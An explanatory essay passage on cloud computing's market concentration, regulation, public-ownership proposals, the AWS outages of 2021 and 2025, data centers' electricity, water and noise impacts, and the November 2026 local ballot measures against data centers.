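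Cheap rental makes it easier to start a business that uses the cloud, but it doesn't help a company compete with Amazon as a cloud provider. In the 2022 interview, Monroe dismissed many AI startups as "spinning up all kinds of nonsense". Anthropic was then about a year old, and Synergy now ranks it among the ten largest sellers of cloud services. Monroe underestimated what such companies could build, but was right that they would need somebody else's data centers.

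### Regulation or public ownership

At the time of the interview, Monroe knew of no active oversight of cloud services. Investigators at the UK's CMA have since recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal label that would let the regulator impose rules on each company. The board chose a milder approach, and in March 2026 the CMA announced that both companies would lower egress fees and make their clouds work better with others, and that it would investigate Microsoft's business software. Tech Policy Press points out that the commitments are not binding and that Amazon faces no such investigation.

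The results so far are modest. In October the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA also decided more could be done to give cloud customers a choice, and in November it began gathering evidence about Kubernetes and the systems that control who may use which cloud service. Its final decision on Microsoft is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

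The European Union's Data Act, as adopted, requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and bans charges for it from January 2027. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that the changes Microsoft and Amazon offered in Britain include extending the act's standards to UK customers. In the calculation above, if $100,000 of the $600,000 cost of moving were egress fees, abolishing them would reduce the saving a rival has to offer from about $16,700 a month to about $13,900. The rewriting and training would still cost $500,000.

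Asad Ramzanali wants American policymakers to encourage competition too, and to make the cloud more resilient. As Issues in Science and Technology summarizes Ramzanali's argument, nearly every part of American life depends on cloud computing, and so does the most advanced AI. Rikap thinks competition is the wrong goal, because the cloud is a natural monopoly, a business that one supplier can run more cheaply than several. Rikap argues that AI services improve as they process more data, so dividing customers among many providers would make every service worse.

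Amazon, the biggest provider, has recently lost ground to Google, which suggests that size isn't a decisive advantage. AI services also don't improve automatically with use, because a provider has to collect customers' data and train on it, which business contracts often forbid. High costs and lock-in are enough to explain why there are only a few large providers, without assuming that the market tends toward a single one.

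Rikap proposes an international public consortium that would run a cloud democratically. Monroe also argues for public ownership, both in the interview and in an earlier piece, "Public Cloud As a Public Good". Monroe uses "public cloud" to mean one that the public owns, while the industry uses it to mean one that any paying customer can use. The first step would be to nationalize some of the existing infrastructure. People in neglected places would then learn to run community systems, which could, for example, work out the local effects of climate change. Monroe's model is Cybersyn, an early-1970s project in Salvador Allende's Chile to help manage the state's factories with a computer and a network of telex machines.

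Public ownership addresses Monroe's objection, which rules on switching providers can't do because a customer who moves from Amazon to Google still depends on a private company. But if computing is a means of command and control, a government that owned the data centers would have that power too, and Monroe says little about what would restrain it. Governments outside the United States, such as those in Europe, could take over the data centers on their territory, but the American companies would still own the software that makes them work as a cloud. Monroe also suggests building a separate public system, which would avoid this problem but would have to attract customers who rarely switch providers.

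## Data centers as physical places: outages, electricity, water and local opposition

A publicly owned cloud would still run in buildings full of machines that produce heat and sometimes fail. Monroe objects that the word "cloud" makes the industry look like an unlimited digital resource. Monroe also claims that concentrating so many organizations in a few companies' data centers has created "a new mode of failure", and gives the example of the AWS outage of 7 December 2021, which affected Disney, Netflix, Ring's home cameras and some of Amazon's own operations.

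### The outage of December 2021

AWS has two networks. Customers' programs run on the main one. An internal network carries services that AWS needs to run the cloud itself, such as monitoring, login checks and part of DNS, the system that turns names like web addresses into machines' numerical addresses. Networking devices connect the two.

According to AWS (2021), the trouble began in Northern Virginia at 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, when software automatically tried to add capacity to a service on the main network. Many programs on the internal network reacted unexpectedly, and their attempts to connect overwhelmed the devices between the networks. Programs that received no response tried again, which made the congestion worse.

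Suppose the devices can handle 1,000 attempts a second and normally get 900. A surge of 1,500 leaves 500 unanswered. If the programs that got no answer each try once more in the next second, the devices get 1,400 attempts, then 1,300, and the backlog soon clears. If they each try twice, the devices get 1,900, then 2,700, and the backlog keeps growing. Programs are therefore supposed to wait longer after each failure. AWS's programs had this safeguard, but a bug that had gone unnoticed for years kept them from waiting long enough.

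The congestion also cut engineers off from their monitoring data and slowed the tools they use to install changes. They noticed DNS errors first and had fixed them by 9:28 a.m., which helped several services but didn't end the outage. The devices recovered fully at 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the start, and one service was still working through its backlog at 6:40 p.m. For most of that time customers couldn't open a support case, because the support center relied on the same internal network.

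Servers that customers had already rented kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 2:40 p.m. A site like the one at Libros might have got through a quiet day, but in a rush it would have slowed down as it did in the company's own data center, because elasticity depends on starting new servers. Financial apps and food delivery services were among those that went offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS explains last week's cloud outage* (2021).

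### The outage of October 2025

The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about twice as long. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses for its own systems. One program regularly writes a list of the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program enter the newest list into DNS, so that the work continues if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

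1. One copy was unusually slow in applying its list, which was out of date by the time it finished.
2. Another copy applied a much newer list and then began to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy had checked only at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, so it overwrote the new list with the old one.
4. The other copy then deleted that old list, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

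AWS had installed several copies of the software to make the system more reliable, but two of them interfered with each other and caused the fault. The software couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the addresses by hand, which took a little over two and a half hours.

By then the problem had spread to the service that starts rented servers. It relies on DynamoDB to renew a "lease" on each physical machine, and can't place a new server on a machine without one. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewing that they expired again before the service could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, which got the leases working by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then left new servers without a working connection, so they failed their health checks and caused load balancers to drop healthy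 machines. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began.

The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. People who called companies using Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

### Shared failures and separate ones

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centers in one part of the world. Northern Virginia is the largest and oldest, according to Data Center Frontier's *Problems With AWS Network Devices Caused Widespread Cloud Outage*. Of the five major incidents AWS lists between September 2021 and October 2025, four happened there. Unrelated companies may depend on the same database or login service in the region. A company that has never dealt with Amazon may still depend on AWS if it buys its payroll software from an AWS customer.

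Customers can't always see these dependencies. In October 2025, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region of the world, because a defect made Redshift check their login details in Virginia.

One objection to Monroe is that a company's own data center also fails, as the one at Libros did every busy season. In *The Staggering Ecological Impacts of Computation and the Cloud*, the anthropologist Steven Gonzalez Monserrate recalls helping a technician at four in the morning when a rack of computers overheated and began to shut down. Three standby air conditioners started within two minutes and saved the rack, but a small company might not have had that many.

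Direct comparisons are scarce because companies have little reason to publish their own failures. Data Center Frontier cites 2021 figures from the Uptime Institute, which sets data center standards, showing that network and software problems were overtaking power failures as the most common cause of downtime. One reason for this shift is that cloud software can often route around a broken power supply. The two AWS outages are consistent with it, since neither began with a broken machine.

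Even if the cloud fails less often, its failures are worse in that they affect many companies at once. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own data centers and each is down for 20 hours a year, at different times. At a typical moment, about two are down. If they all move to a cloud region that is down for 10 hours a year, each company's downtime halves, but all 1,000 are down at the same time. Somebody who can't order from one bookshop can usually try another, unless both rent from the same region. A company choosing where to run its website has no reason to consider this shared risk, because its own service improves. So Monroe is right that the cloud brought a new kind of failure, but the essay gives no reason to think the cloud increased downtime.

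A company can protect itself from a regional outage by keeping a copy of its system in another region. During the October 2025 outage, customers who had copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. According to InfoQ (2025), the outage led engineers to debate this approach and whether to leave the public cloud. Because a second copy costs money all year but is needed for only a few hours, many companies will sensibly do without one. Going without a copy is harder to defend for a service such as Signal, which people may need most when other things have stopped working.

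### Electricity and carbon

Monserrate's article is an excerpt from the case study *The Cloud Is Material* (2022), published about two months before "Clouds". It is typical of critics' arguments at the time. Monserrate wrote that data centers used 200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than some countries, and that a single data center could use as much as 50,000 homes. Monserrate also wrote that the cloud had a larger carbon footprint than the airline industry.

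The airline comparison doesn't fit Monserrate's own figures. In those figures, data centers' electricity accounts for 0.3% of global carbon emissions, and the share reaches 2% only when laptops, smartphones and tablets are included. Most estimates for aviation are between 2% and 3%. The comparison is arguable for digital technology as a whole but far too high for data centers alone. Tech Brew's *'The cloud is not a cloud'* (2022) was more careful, saying that the technology sector's emissions "may be larger than aviation" and that the sector was still working out how to measure them.

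Data centers' electricity use has grown a great deal since then. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts it at 485 TWh in 2025 and forecasts about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. The 2030 forecast has barely changed from the 945 TWh in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* a year earlier, partly because shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. In November 2026, the IEA was still warning that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

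The IEA also expects data centers' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of the emissions from generating electricity, and a smaller share of all emissions. Monserrate was right that the cloud's electricity use would become a serious matter, but data centers still produce only a small part of the world's carbon emissions.

AI accounts for much of the growth in data centers' electricity use but probably less than half of the total so far. The IEA says that use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. Data centers of all kinds used about 70 TWh more than the year before. If all of that increase was at AI-focused sites, they used about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. Their share could be larger only if use at other data centers fell. The IEA expects AI-focused use to triple by 2030, so AI could well account for most of the total by then.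 These figures don't measure AI's use exactly, because ordinary data centers run AI too.

### Large data centers are efficient but hard on their neighbors

Monserrate cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that moving the whole cloud into hyperscale data centers might cut its energy use by as much as 25%. More efficient cooling explains a good part of this. Cooling takes between 7% and 30% of a data center's electricity, depending on efficiency, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Monserrate's own figure is well above that range, at more than 40% in most data centers. If a data center cut cooling from 30% to 7% of its electricity and its other uses stayed the same, its total use would fall by about a quarter. Pooling customers also saves energy because fewer servers sit idle.

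So if Libros had stayed in its own data center, it would probably have used more electricity for the same work. But saving 25% of Monserrate's 200 TWh would save 50 TWh, less than the growth in 2025 alone. Growth has outpaced efficiency in AI too. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but total use has risen because more people use AI and some newer uses, such as making videos, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

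Efficiency also does not help the people who live near data centers. According to Down To Earth, a conventional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a hyperscale one built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more, as much as 100,000 households use. The global share of 3% averages many places with no large data centers and a few with many. The IEA expects data centers to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030, and for more than half in Japan.

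Whether a data center raises other people's bills depends on the local grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year for power stations and lines, and sells 1 TWh. Customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A 100-megawatt data center running steadily adds about 0.88 TWh. If the existing equipment can supply it, customers share the same costs over 1.88 TWh and pay 5.3 cents. If the utility has to build equipment that costs another $150 million a year, they pay 13.3 cents. The IEA makes the same argument without the numbers, and adds that governments can decide who pays for new equipment. A regulator could charge the data center for it, though residents would still bear some risk if the company used less power than it had asked for.

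### Water and noise

Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water, which uses less electricity than air conditioning. Monserrate, who spent six months in Mesa, Arizona, points out that this can improve a company's carbon figures while straining local water supplies. Some politicians in Mesa opposed new data centers for that reason.

Monserrate writes that the US National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, uses seven million gallons of water a day, which is probably several times too high. Evaporating that much water would carry away about 750 megawatts of heat, and nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Even if half the water ran down the drain, the site would have to use almost four times as much electricity as a 100-megawatt AI data center, which is hard to believe of a building that was running before 2022. By the same math, a 100-megawatt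 site that got rid of all its heat by evaporation would use a little under a million gallons a day, and one that recirculated its water or relied on outside air could use much less.

David Mytton, who writes about the environmental effects of computing, argues in the post "Overestimating AI's water footprint" that researchers should choose the inputs to their models more carefully, because overestimates undermine efforts to reduce the damage. A national or global total would be of limited use anyway, because using a million gallons a day may be a minor matter beside a large river but a serious one in a desert town.

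Noise is an even more local problem. In Chandler, Arizona, residents near a data center run by CyrusOne told Monserrate about a constant mechanical whine that kept them awake. The authorities often took no action because the sound was below the legal decibel limit. Residents said the noise was so hard to bear because it was a steady tone at a pitch close to that of human speech. A nurse there reported higher blood pressure after the noise began. These interviews can't establish that the data center made anyone ill, but they show that a decibel limit can fail to address what people are complaining about.

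### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. CNBC describes all 41 as proposals to restrict construction, but Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) shows that 13 were proposals to allow or support it, which voters rejected.

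| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, local votes on large projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Refused rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and measures reach the ballot only where someone cares enough to put them there, so the results are weak evidence about the country as a whole. Opposition in Ohio extends beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat there after calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". If the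 word "cloud" once hid the industry from the public, as Monroe argues, it no longer does in Ohio.

Opponents of data centers worry about water, electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids, according to Trapnell. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control to these concerns. Supporters say data centers bring jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Many of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens, so the tax revenue is probably the better argument. How much a town receives depends on the incentives it offers the developer. Voters in Perry, Ohio, seem to have had this in mind when they required hyperscale developers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

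Four Ohio towns, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, the top of Down To Earth's range for a conventional one. A company like Libros could still build its own data center in any of these towns, but a cloud provider could not build a hyperscale one. The bans don't reduce demand for computing, so developers will look for other towns. Three more local votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.
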